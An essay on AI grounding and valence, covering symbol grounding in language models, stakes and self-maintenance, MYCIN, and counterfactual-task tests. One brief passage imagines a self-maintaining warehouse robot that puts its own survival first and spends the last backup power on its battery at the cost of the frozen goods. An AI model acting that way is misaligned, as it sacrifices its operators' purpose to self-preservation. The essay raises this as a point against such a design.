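The researchers changed the situation by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After one swap, every picture of a 0 had the label "nine" and every picture of a 9 had the label "zero". They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each version twenty times.

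With no swaps, the constant learning rate gave the best results, and the self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every hundred images, the accuracy of the network with the constant rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also recovered quickly when periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, though it tended to keep its high learning rate after the frequent swaps ended. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

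Man and colleagues list several limits. They used only two simple sets of images and did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate. The network also never had to handle an unfamiliar image, since only the labels changed. It received the new labels as feedback, so it could learn quickly after a swap, but it had no way to get the first swapped digit right.

A more serious doubt is whether having something at stake made the difference. The network may have done well simply because it tried a different learning rate and kept whichever worked better. Testing this would require a network that tries higher and lower rates in the same way but has no digits to ingest. The researchers compared their network only with a constant rate and a random one.

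Their explanation also differs from their published pseudocode. They say that mistaking one digit for another can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect and so harm itself. But in the pseudocode, the change in the learning rate depends on how the network classifies the digit, not on the actual digit. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7 and ingests it, the rate goes up, as it predicted. Unless the program they ran differs on this point, misclassifying a digit never makes the predicted effect wrong. Either way, the network evaluates the options by their accuracy, a standard the researchers chose.

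### Beings that maintain themselves

Some biologists would say that Man and colleagues gave their network the wrong kind of stake. The network continues to exist whatever its learning rate, whereas a cell dies unless it keeps making and repairing its own parts. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that only a being that maintains itself in this way has goals of its own, and that a system without such goals cannot discover truly new opportunities.

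Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman base their argument on *affordances*, the things that an object allows a particular agent to do. An engine block is part of a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight, keep wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. They argue that nobody could list every possible use, because the uses depend on the goals and circumstances of whoever finds the engine. An algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its designer has defined, so it can't find new ones outside that set. An organism can find new uses because it has needs of its own and can recognise that an unfamiliar object would meet one of them.

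Jaeger and several co-authors extended the claim in 2024. Many real situations are *ill-defined*, meaning that nobody has specified the options or which facts count. Before you can calculate anything, you have to decide what is relevant. They argued that an algorithm can't make this decision because it can operate only on a problem that someone has already defined. They also argued that living things make it because they have to stay alive in a world that can harm them.

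This is the best version of the idea that only a system that knows what an engine is would think of a forklift. Being alive also gives a system a real advantage, because what counts as bad for it is open-ended. A substance that kills an organism is bad for it even if nobody has ever listed that substance, whereas the robot's score covers only the harms its programmer included.

An organism can't use this standard unless it can detect the harm. Carbon monoxide is bad for people by the open-ended standard, but that doesn't help anyone in a house with a faulty boiler. A carbon monoxide detector does help, even though nothing is at stake for the detector. Having a stake also isn't enough to produce good ideas. Bacteria maintain themselves, but they can't find a new use for an engine block.

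The lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show that no program could find a new one. Levesque's pamphlet gives the right answer to any sum, though there is no complete list of sums either. A program with information about weight, hardness and shape could search for heavy things with hard corners when it needed to crack a coconut. This would be much less reliable than addition, because cracking coconuts has no exact procedure. The program could also use only the kinds of information it had, but people can't consider properties they know nothing about either.

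The argument about relevance also proves too much, because if every decision about relevance needed an earlier one, organisms could never make any. Organisms can make them because evolution gave them senses and habits of attention that favour some facts over others. This is an inductive bias, and a program can have one too. The biologists would answer that an organism can revise its bias as its needs change. This may be the real difference between organisms and many programs, but showing it would require comparing how well each revises its bias, and being alive does not guarantee that an organism does this better.

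The open-ended standard may even be the wrong one for practical purposes. A self-maintaining robot that put its own survival first might use the last of the backup power to charge its battery instead of keeping the ice cream frozen. A principled decision can serve somebody else's purpose, and the warehouse needs a robot that at least behaves as if it cares about parcels.

### Functional and felt valence

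"Cares" is ambiguous in that sentence because valence has two senses. A state has negative valence in the functional sense if it leads the system to rank outcomes lower, try to leave the state and avoid returning to it. The robot's low-battery penalty does at least part of this. A state has negative valence in the felt sense if it is unpleasant to be in. The regress argument requires only the functional sense, since its conclusion is that something must move the planner.

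Some defenders go further and conclude that the planner must be conscious. They reason that evolution had to make the planner identify with the body it controls, so that it would treat damage to the body as bad for itself. They say an outcome can matter to someone in this way only if it feels like something when it happens. But they have already explained, without mentioning feeling, how the signals hold the planner's attention, outweigh its other concerns and shape its later plans, and they give no reason why the same signals would fail if nobody felt them.

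A medical condition called *pain asymbolia* seems to support the extra step. People who have it can tell that something is hurting them and where, but it doesn't bother them. Moncoucy and colleagues report that these patients don't show distress or try to protect themselves, even when the injury could be permanent. The researchers conclude that the unpleasantness of pain motivates people to look after their bodies. However, the condition removes the unpleasant feeling and the motivation together, so we can't tell from it whether the feeling produces the motivation or the same brain damage affects both.

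Moncoucy and colleagues accept that processes like these could work without consciousness, but only as a logical possibility. They think that in the actual world, feelings evolved to signal what was good or bad for an animal and then became worth having for their own sake. That would explain why people go bungee jumping, which does nothing for their survival. This is a reasonable hypothesis about animals, but it does not show that a designer who didn't start from an animal would need to use feelings.

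Harnad is much more sceptical about what feeling can explain. In *Why Are Some Functions Felt Rather Than Just ‘Functed’?*, he equates consciousness with feeling and sets a test for any theory of its purpose. The theory must take something that people do consciously and explain why doing exactly the same thing without feeling anything would have been less useful to them. He thinks no theory can pass this test without "telekinetic dualism", which treats feeling as an extra force that moves matter. He accepts that people feel, but argues that once a theory has explained everything a feeling is supposed to do, there is nothing left for the feeling itself to do.

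Solms rejects the assumption behind this test. He thinks a feeling and the brain activity that goes with it are the same thing seen from two sides, so one should not ask what the feeling adds. He also thinks philosophers made the problem look harder by focusing on vision and memory, which can both operate unconsciously, rather than on feeling, which he thinks cannot. He asks, "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"?

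That question is less helpful than it seems. Nobody would call a state a feeling if nobody felt it, but that is only a fact about the word. A state could still have all the effects of hunger in a system that felt nothing, and we would need another name for it. Solms may be right that hunger in people is one thing with two sides, but Harnad can accept that and still ask why it has a felt side.

On their own, good choices in new cases are weak evidence of consciousness. A choice is evidence that a system feels only if a system with feelings would be more likely to make it than one without them. If a program that feels nothing and a conscious player would both choose the good decks 95% of the time, then choosing those decks shows that a player has some way of ranking them, but not whether the player feels anything.

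A rat may go into the cold to get tastier food. In people, such trade-offs usually involve feelings, and rats share much of their evolutionary history with people, so the rat's choice adds to other evidence that rats have feelings. A robot that trades parcels against battery charge does not share this history, and its designers can show exactly how it makes the trade.

Bad choices are also weak evidence that nothing matters to the system. The patients who kept choosing from decks they knew to be bad were awake, could discuss what they were doing, and still reacted to wins and losses.

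## Whether words learned from text are grounded

Damasio's patients knew what a deck of cards was because they had handled one. A language model trained only on text has never handled any object, but it can describe the card game and explain why a mirror doesn't belong on a top shelf. It learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of human writing. Whether its words could be about cards and mirrors depends partly on how much can be learned about the world from that writing.

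### What a text carries

Nobody today can read Linear A, the script of the Minoans. In one thought experiment, someone finds a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in it. The book is almost useless to an English reader until a short text turns up with the same passages in Linear A and English. If the reader can work out the language from that text, they can learn far more from the encyclopaedia than the short text contained.

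By contrast, no short translation key could turn an equally long book of random characters into a true description of the world, because the key itself would have to contain nearly all the facts. So the encyclopaedia carried information about the world before anybody could read it.

Patterns in the book are also evidence of what its words stand for. Suppose a reader thinks that "snark" means "fur" and that "gavagai" is equally likely to mean "rabbit" or "cooked meal". If fur comes up in 60% of passages about rabbits and 2% of passages about meals, one passage containing both words raises the probability of "rabbit" to 0.6/0.62, or about 97%.

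But this reader already has a guess about "snark" and knows that rabbits have fur. The task is therefore like the easier version of Harnad's dictionary example, in which the learner already has a first language. A language model starts without one, and at first it can learn from the pattern only that two unknown tokens occur together.

The evidence also doesn't show how a word applies to new cases. If the encyclopaedia's writer had only seen white rabbits, "gavagai" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" and the writer might believe that all rabbits are white. Every sentence in the book fits both readings, but they differ on whether a brown rabbit is a "gavagai". The writer's own past use of the word may not settle that question either, as with "bos" and the purple cow.

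### A limit on learning from assertions

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system could learn meaning from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they distinguished the observable marks of language from meaning, which they defined as the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate. They imagined two castaways exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts sending its own replies. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, though language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

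One objection is that text contains indirect clues to meaning, because people tend to write things that are true. For example, programmers write checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which pass only if the two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much a perfect learner could learn from such assertions.

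Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. After finitely many questions, it has to produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask anything, then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ is the value of expression *e* in context *κ*, *μ*(*e*) is the learner's representation of *e*, and *δ* is the second program, the learner succeeds if, for all expressions that are valid in the context,

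⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | *κ*⟧ if and only if *δ*(*μ*(*e*), *μ*(*e*′) | *κ*) answers "same"

The same learner and the same second program must work for every language in the class.

This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. To represent "2 + 2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and queries whether each has the same value as "2 + 2". It stops at the first "yes" and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. "3 + 1" gets the same number, so the second program can determine that the two expressions are equal. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

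Neither program has to identify what "four" refers to. Merrill and colleagues accept that if understanding means identifying objects in the world, a system with access only to text doesn't understand. They ask whether it could at least emulate a system that does understand.

"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" (Merrill et al., 2021) proves that a learner that can only ask questions about a language's expressions sometimes can't represent their meaning correctly if values change with context. Suppose a family of programming languages differs only in a hidden number *M*, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent the expression "*n* < *M*", where each program supplies its own *n*. If *M* is infinite and the learner asks about *n* = 3, 10 and 1,000, the expression is true each time. The learner would get the same answers, and build the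 same representation, if *M* were 1,001. But at *n* = 1,001 the expression is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001, so any program that relies on that representation must be wrong about one of the two languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because *M* could always be just above the largest *n* the learner tried.

This is very close to Kripke's example of quus, and a person would fail too, because someone with good eyesight who ran the program finitely many times couldn't rule out a larger *M*. Merrill and colleagues compare *M* to a cryptographic key, since anyone who knows it can work out every program. Senses would help only if *M* were written somewhere. If *n* has a known maximum, the learner can also find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a maximum of a million.

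Natural language fits these assumptions only partly. Words such as "it" change their value with context, so the positive result doesn't cover English. The value of "that" can depend on things outside the text, which Merrill and colleagues expect to make learning harder. But their definition allows no mistakes in any context, a standard that people don't meet. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, and they leave a version that tolerates errors to future work. A model could therefore learn from text to judge most new contexts well without contradicting the theorem.

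### Starting from words alone

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad discusses the suggestion that language models are grounded indirectly, through other people's experience, just as blind people learn about colour from sighted people. He replies that blind people connect what they hear to things they have touched, heard and done, whereas a model that has only text can connect words only to other words. In his view, the model's words have meaning only for its users, and the same is true of Siri.

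Harnad also denies that it matters how a model stores its words. A language model represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. The vectors for "horse" and "donkey" may therefore be similar, although the words look nothing alike. Harnad answers that calculating with vectors is still manipulating symbols, which might as well be zeros and ones. That is true of the computer's circuits, but it is equally true of the simulated networks that he and Cangelosi used to test his theory, so it can't be what makes language models ungrounded.

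Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree with Harnad that these models lack grounding. They argue that the models succeed because they *circumvent* the symbol grounding problem by exploiting text whose human writers had already connected its words to the world.

They compare two ways of answering a question. A person in situation *h* can consult reliable writing and interpret it, which yields a set of propositions, *P*human(*h*). The same person can instead type a prompt into a model and interpret its output, which yields *P*AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

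*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*)

and any proposition that appears only in the model's set is a hallucination. An ambiguous prompt calls for more caution. If a cook and a biologist both ask whether a tomato is a fruit, the safe answer contains only propositions that belong to both of their sets.

Floridi and colleagues point out that a sound answer may still be false, for example if every document still describes the warm room as the cold store. A person can check by opening the door. The framework includes this direct link between people and the world, but no direct link between the model and the world.

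The framework's account of meaning is less helpful for deciding whether Harnad is right. On this account, a model's output becomes a set of propositions only when a user interprets it. This reasonably describes how people use chatbots, but it assumes that the meaning comes from the user, so it can't show that the model's internal states have no meaning of their own.

### States that training selects

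Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of a language model's internal states do refer to the world. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it represents *referential grounding*. In their view, Harnad's proposal only connects words to sensory representations and doesn't explain how those representations refer to things in the world.

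To illustrate the distinction, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything people sense and do from birth. A network then trains on millions of these recordings by predicting what comes next. Its representation of "football" would have links to kicking, grass and the sound of a ball, but it would have learned from data that people produced, just as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree. Harnad could reply that a network which only predicts recordings still can't pick up a ball.

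The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions, both adapted from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for the information condition is that the world shapes what people write. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can talk about because they learned the word from others. Those people have dealt directly with many other things, though, which weakens the comparison. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference.

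For the selection condition, they rely mainly on the training that follows after a model has learned to predict text. In a common procedure, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. If an internal state helps the model give true answers about uranium, training tends to preserve it for that reason. When the state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed at its function, so the answer can count as a mistake under the theory.

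One weakness of training on human feedback is that people can only reward what they believe to be true. During training, the true answers were mostly also the ones people approved of, so the training history is consistent with either function, giving true answers or giving approved ones. Similarly, the frog's history is consistent with detecting either flies or small, dark moving things. The two functions produce different answers when a question is new and people's first opinion about it is wrong. Training on tasks with checkable answers partly avoids this problem, because a program that fails its tests earns no reward even if people approve of it.

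Others think the theory's requirements are too weak. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the 2026 summary, objected that engineers also select the states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such states refer to temperature or pressure, because they don't claim that a system with referring states has a mind or understands anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that they have solved the problem.

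Harnad replied to the abstract of the 2023 version, writing that the connection he requires is the ability to recognise and handle the things that words stand for, which a text-only model lacks. He added that Coelho Mollo and Millière were not discussing what he had meant by grounding, and he seems to be right. They ask what an internal state refers to, while he asks what it would take for words to mean something to the system, so a model could have states that refer to uranium without being grounded in his sense.

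### Meaning as conceptual role

The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model doesn't need reference to have meaning. They thought meaning lies in *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts in a system's thinking, and that models could learn much of this from text. People know what "unicorn" means even though there are no unicorns, and knowing what "and" means seems to be just knowing how to reason with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that conceptual role may be enough for words like "and".

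They don't think it is enough for most other words, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, and something outside them has to determine which one fits our world. For example, a reader could learn from text alone that most people write with their right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left, but not which side is "left" and which is "right".

For many new inputs, this gap makes no difference. A warehouse program that has learned from text how mirrors relate to glass, falling and breaking can keep a mirror off the top shelf the first time it reads the word on a label. Its choice depends on features relevant to the purpose, so in that sense it isn't arbitrary, whether or not "mirror" refers to anything for the program. A robot told to turn left does need to know which side is left, but a single demonstration would teach it that.

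Some experiments suggest that models trained on text learn the structure of parts of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière review several from 2021 to 2023, which used models that are now old. Liétard and colleagues used the models' internal representations to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries shared a border. The predictions were better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Abdou and colleagues found that the representations of colour words corresponded to a colour scale designed to reflect how people perceive differences between colours.

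Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a prompt containing some colour names with their numerical codes, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. In another test, they gave it small grids made of text characters, with examples of words such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 did well with the colours, and it could apply the direction words even when the researchers rotated the grids. It seems to have learned how directions relate to one another. The examples established which direction was which, just as the short bilingual text makes the encyclopaedia readable.

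The colour codes and grids in that experiment were also text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière report other work that compared text with images. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found that a simple conversion could map the representations in 12 language models onto those in 14 vision models, and that the match was closer for larger models. Merullo and colleagues used a similar conversion to feed images into a language model, and the model often produced accurate captions.

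A matching structure alone doesn't establish reference, because such matches are too easy to find. Five words in alphabetical order can be paired with five towns in order of size, but that doesn't make the words about the towns. The case for reference is stronger if the system uses the structure and if training preserved the structure because it matched.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game can meet both conditions. Researchers have found that such models encode the position on the board and that this encoding affects the moves they predict. Coelho Mollo and Millière cautiously suggest that predicting text may be enough for reference in domains like this. However, a board game is an unusually easy case because, as Haugeland's dominoes illustrated, a game is nothing more than its pattern of permitted moves. A model that has the pattern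 therefore has everything there is to represent. This is not true of horses, which have properties such as weight and smell beyond the pattern of words about them.

### Tracing a word to its surroundings

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that connects a word to what is around the speaker. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of speech to and around young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". Each word had two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models had to learn that "book" in a note was related to "book" in speech.

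In the test, a model received a note such as "asked for a new book", followed by the spoken words "I love this". The researchers measured the surprise (−log *p*) of the spoken word "book". They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured the surprise again. They tested 100 common nouns, with ten sentence patterns for each.

As training went on, the right word became less and less surprising after a matching note, but remained surprising after a mismatched one. Early in training, the benefit of a matching note for each word was closely related to how often the word's two versions had appeared near each other. That relationship later weakened while the benefit kept growing, so the models had learned more than these counts.

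Wu and colleagues then examined the *attention heads* of a twelve-layer model, which move information from one token to another. They called a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its measured effect on the prediction came from moving information from the noun in the note to the position just before the missing word. These heads were mostly in the seventh and eighth layers. The researchers switched them off and, for comparison, switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

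| Training steps | Average number of aggregate heads | Surprise with all heads on | Surprise with aggregate heads off | Surprise with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Switching off the aggregate heads after 20,000 steps lowered the typical probability of the right word from about 0.85% to 0.36%, assuming the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in this field. The researchers had picked these heads for their influence on the prediction, so some effect was to be expected. But they used the same measure to pick another group, which gathers information at the noun in the note, and switching that group off did no harm. This suggests that the route from the note to the spoken word matters.

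In this test, however, the "environment" consists of notes that somebody wrote. The model connects one set of words to another, and Wu and colleagues themselves say the experiment can be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to each other, as they are in Harnad's dictionary.

They repeated the experiment with dialogues about photographs. In place of the notes, the model received each photograph as a set of patches, produced by a vision network trained on images without any text. In the mismatched condition, image-generating software had painted over the object. After 300,000 training steps, switching off the heads that drew mainly on the patches showing the object raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. This is much closer to what Harnad proposed, because the word now depends on a processed image of the thing.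 But the target words were common, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do with an object it had no word for.

### Models that train on images and actions

Many current models learn from more than text, so they are no longer like someone who has only a dictionary. Some also learn to act. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the positions of a robot's body and records of its movements.

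They still hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels, and a text model doesn't gain new meanings by sending commands to a separate program that moves a robot. The newer robots differ because training preserves some of their internal states for helping them choose actions that succeed. Harnad could welcome this too, although he would require a robot that learns on its own and can do roughly what a person can over a lifetime. The two sides are closer on these robots than on text-only models because both can point to the robots' interactions with actual things.

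Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that even if a model's states refer, they may not correspond to human concepts, because the model's training rewarded different things. A warehouse robot might have a state for "safe to lift by the corners" where people have the concept "fragile". The two could match on every parcel the robot has handled but differ on the next one.

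## How symbolic programs and language models have met new cases

According to the testable version of the argument, if a system's symbols mean nothing to it, features unrelated to the purpose will determine how it handles a new input. Programs have been handling new inputs since the 1970s, so we can compare this prediction with the results.

### MYCIN and the rusty car

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The doctor answered questions about symptoms and laboratory tests by typing single words or stock phrases, and the program recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action that the program carried out if the pattern matched something in the database.

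In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) reported that the program MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. So a program working only on the shapes of symbols could do well on new cases of a known kind.

McCarthy then described how MYCIN, if told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before the two weeks ended. McCarthy pointed out that the program had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

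MYCIN would recommend tetracycline for the next cholera patient too, so the choice isn't random. Tetracycline is also a sensible drug to use against the bacterium, so the choice doesn't depend on an irrelevant feature. The choice comes from the experts who supplied the rules. They wanted to kill bacteria in order to save patients, but only the goal of killing bacteria got into the program.

MYCIN did better in one respect with bacteria it had no symbol for. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and McCarthy complained that MYCIN responded to any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". That message is unhelpful, but the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. The cholera advice is more dangerous because it comes with no warning that the program lacks the knowledge to handle the case.

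*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes an imaginary case in which a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given the details of a ten-year-old car with patches of rust and diagnoses the car with measles.

Diagnosing measles from rust would be arbitrary in the sense that the diagnosis depends on something irrelevant. But whether the program could avoid this mistake depends largely on the information it receives. If the form has boxes only for age and symptoms, and someone writes "ten" and "reddish spots", a doctor who sees only the form might also diagnose measles. If the form also has a box for what the patient is, a single rule that only living things get diseases would prevent the mistake.

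None of these researchers attributed the failures to a lack of grounding. McCarthy partly blamed the way the programs stored facts. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to work out that the dog will hear an intruder step on the gravel. A rule like MYCIN's stores a fact only as part of one procedure, so the program can't use the fact for anything else.

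Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed a shortage of knowledge. An expert program performs at a high level within the limits of its knowledge, but beyond them its performance "falls off precipitously". People also get worse outside their field, but they have more general knowledge to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, think of the current as water and look for leaks, or switch the circuit off and on again.

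DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, provided evidence that specific knowledge made a large difference. For one typical molecule, there were 42,867,912 possible arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how atoms bond reduced these to 14,715,814, rules for reading one kind of measurement reduced them to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry reduced them to 1,074,648. Once the researchers added rules for reading a second kind of measurement, only one candidate remained, and the program didn't need a rule for that particular molecule to find it.

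To keep programs from failing outside their area of expertise, Lenat proposed adding common knowledge on a huge scale. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a project to do this. The approach conflicts with the view of Harnad, who thought that each added rule would only relate symbols to more symbols. Lenat and Feigenbaum partly agreed with him, since they thought that the metaphors in ordinary language eventually rest on bodily notions such as up, cold and pain. Language models later acquired a great deal of common knowledge in a different way, by learning it from text.

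### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to reply to islanders' messages from the text alone. The example was meant to show that this kind of learning would fail. One islander writes that an angry bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with the sticks she has. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick. *To Dissect an Octopus* explains that it would probably have to fall back on vague replies of a kind common in the messages.

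Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, prompts about the bear and simple arithmetic. They printed five of its continuations of "Three plus five equals" and concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2. They added that they would say the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text.

The arithmetic prediction failed almost immediately. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). After seeing a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so it can't have been looking up most of the answers. But it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right. Anyone following Levesque's pamphlet would have got them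 all, so whatever GPT-3 had learned handled new additions better than a table would, but less reliably than the general rule.

The bear example is a less useful test because the right answer depends on the species. In North America, the usual advice is to fight back against a black bear but to play dead if a grizzly attacks in self-defence. A good adviser would need to ask which it was, or cover both.

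A bigger problem is that the bear is new to the octopus but not to a language model. The octopus has only overheard two islanders, who presumably rarely discussed bear attacks, while a model's training data covers much of the internet and includes a lot of advice for hikers. Chatbots can now give usable advice about bears, but so can a person who has only read about them. This shows that people and models can learn such advice from text, which Bender and Koller's argument made doubtful, but it doesn't show how a model would cope with an animal missing from its training data.

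Someone tried an informal version of that test by asking a GPT chatbot how to defend against a "wayfarble" with only "deens". The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as staying calm and keeping a distance, and also suggested using the deens as a distraction. The words "defend" and "against" are enough to prompt most of this advice. Staying calm is good advice about almost any attacker, much as ELIZA's stock lines could follow almost any remark. But it is still relevant to defending oneself, so it isn't arbitrary in the way ELIZA's replies were.

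Rerunning old prompts on new models is a poor way to measure progress. Communications of the ACM published a criticism of one such comparison, which used six prompts that GPT-3 had failed. Six prompts are too few, and a test that includes only prompts the old model failed can show improvement but not deterioration.

Early models sometimes chose answers arbitrarily. In *On form versus meaning*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) had GPT-3 write an essay proving that a system trained on form can never learn meaning, and later one for the opposite view. One of his readers asked GPT-3 four times, a few minutes apart, whether the Riemann zeta function has any nontrivial zeros with a real part other than 1/2, which mathematicians had not settled. Its answers were, in order, that it didn't know, that there were none, that there were infinitely many, and that it believed there were some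 but wasn't sure how to prove it.

These answers fail the test of treating like cases alike, partly because chatbots usually pick each token with some randomness, which a programmer can turn off. The question is among the most famous in mathematics and surely appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so it was not a new case.

### A predicted plateau

Alongside the Linear A encyclopaedia, its creator predicted in November 2020 that models like GPT-3 would level off at or near the best human ability, because their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded.

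The reasoning was that a model could predict human writing either by working out what the physical world will do, including the people in it, or by using a much simpler model of how people write. If the simpler method works well, training would not push the model to develop the other one. The model would then match what a person would write but not improve on it.

To tell the two methods apart, you need a case where they give different results. Suppose a model has to continue a diary that ends, "If it's sunny tomorrow, I'll go away for two days without you, dear diary." A model that works out that tomorrow will be sunny should predict a blank page, while one that only continues the text will probably write another entry. But if the diarist has made the same promise before and then left a gap, the second model could predict the blank page too. A correct prediction therefore helps distinguish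 the methods only if you know that nothing similar was in the training data.

Predicting text can involve modelling both the world and writers, though, because people write down tide tables and laboratory results as well as diaries. Predicting the next number in a tide table means predicting the tide, and knowing how people write is not much help. To predict such numbers correctly more often than people do, a model would need to find a regularity that people have missed. Training on text can therefore reward going beyond human knowledge, but only where the text records something people don't control.

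The prediction is also hard to score because human ability differs enormously between tasks, and a model could exceed it at one and fall far short at another. The reasoning behind the prediction depends on what training rewards. Its author listed reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, as one thing that could push a model towards a deeper understanding of the world. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, often on tasks with checkable answers, where writing what a person would have written is no longer enough. A current model that surpassed people would therefore be weak evidence against the prediction about models trained mainly on text.

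The author suggested a more definite test, giving GPT-3 all the physics papers written up to 1904 to see if it came up with relativity. Einstein published the special theory in 1905. The author suggested leaving out the papers of Hendrik Lorentz, who had already found some of the equations, and would have been "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if GPT-3 had succeeded.

This test wouldn't work with GPT-3, whose training data included relativity. It requires a model trained from scratch on old text. A group at the University of Zurich has trained a family of small models this way, called Ranke-4B, with several cut-off dates. The earliest is 1913, which is too late for special relativity but early enough for general relativity. Nineteenth-century astronomers had noticed that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, so the 1913 model's training text could include one of the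 main clues.

If a language model trained only on text from before general relativity discovered the theory, that would be impressive, provided the experimenters could show that no later text had slipped in and that their prompts hadn't given away the answer. A failure would tell us much less. Thousands of physicists read the same papers and had eyes, hands and laboratories, but they didn't discover general relativity either, so we couldn't conclude that the model failed because it lacked grounding.

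### Changing the rules

Researchers can make a task unfamiliar by changing one of its rules. Zhaofeng Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One was addition in base nine, in which the number after 8 is written 10. In base ten, 25 + 37 = 62, but in base nine the answer is 63, because the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. In another task, they swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game and asked whether an opening was legal.

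GPT-4 and the other models often did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding in base ten and much less accurate in base nine. The argument about ungrounded symbols partly predicts this. If a model answers 62 to the base-nine question, it does so because people usually write numbers in base ten, which is irrelevant once the question specifies base nine.

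However, a lack of meaning can't explain this mistake. If you changed the table of digit pairs in Levesque's pamphlet to base nine, a reader who didn't know what the marks meant would still get every answer right. A simple program can do the same. GPT-4 did worse because it had a strong tendency to use base ten and an unreliable procedure for base nine.

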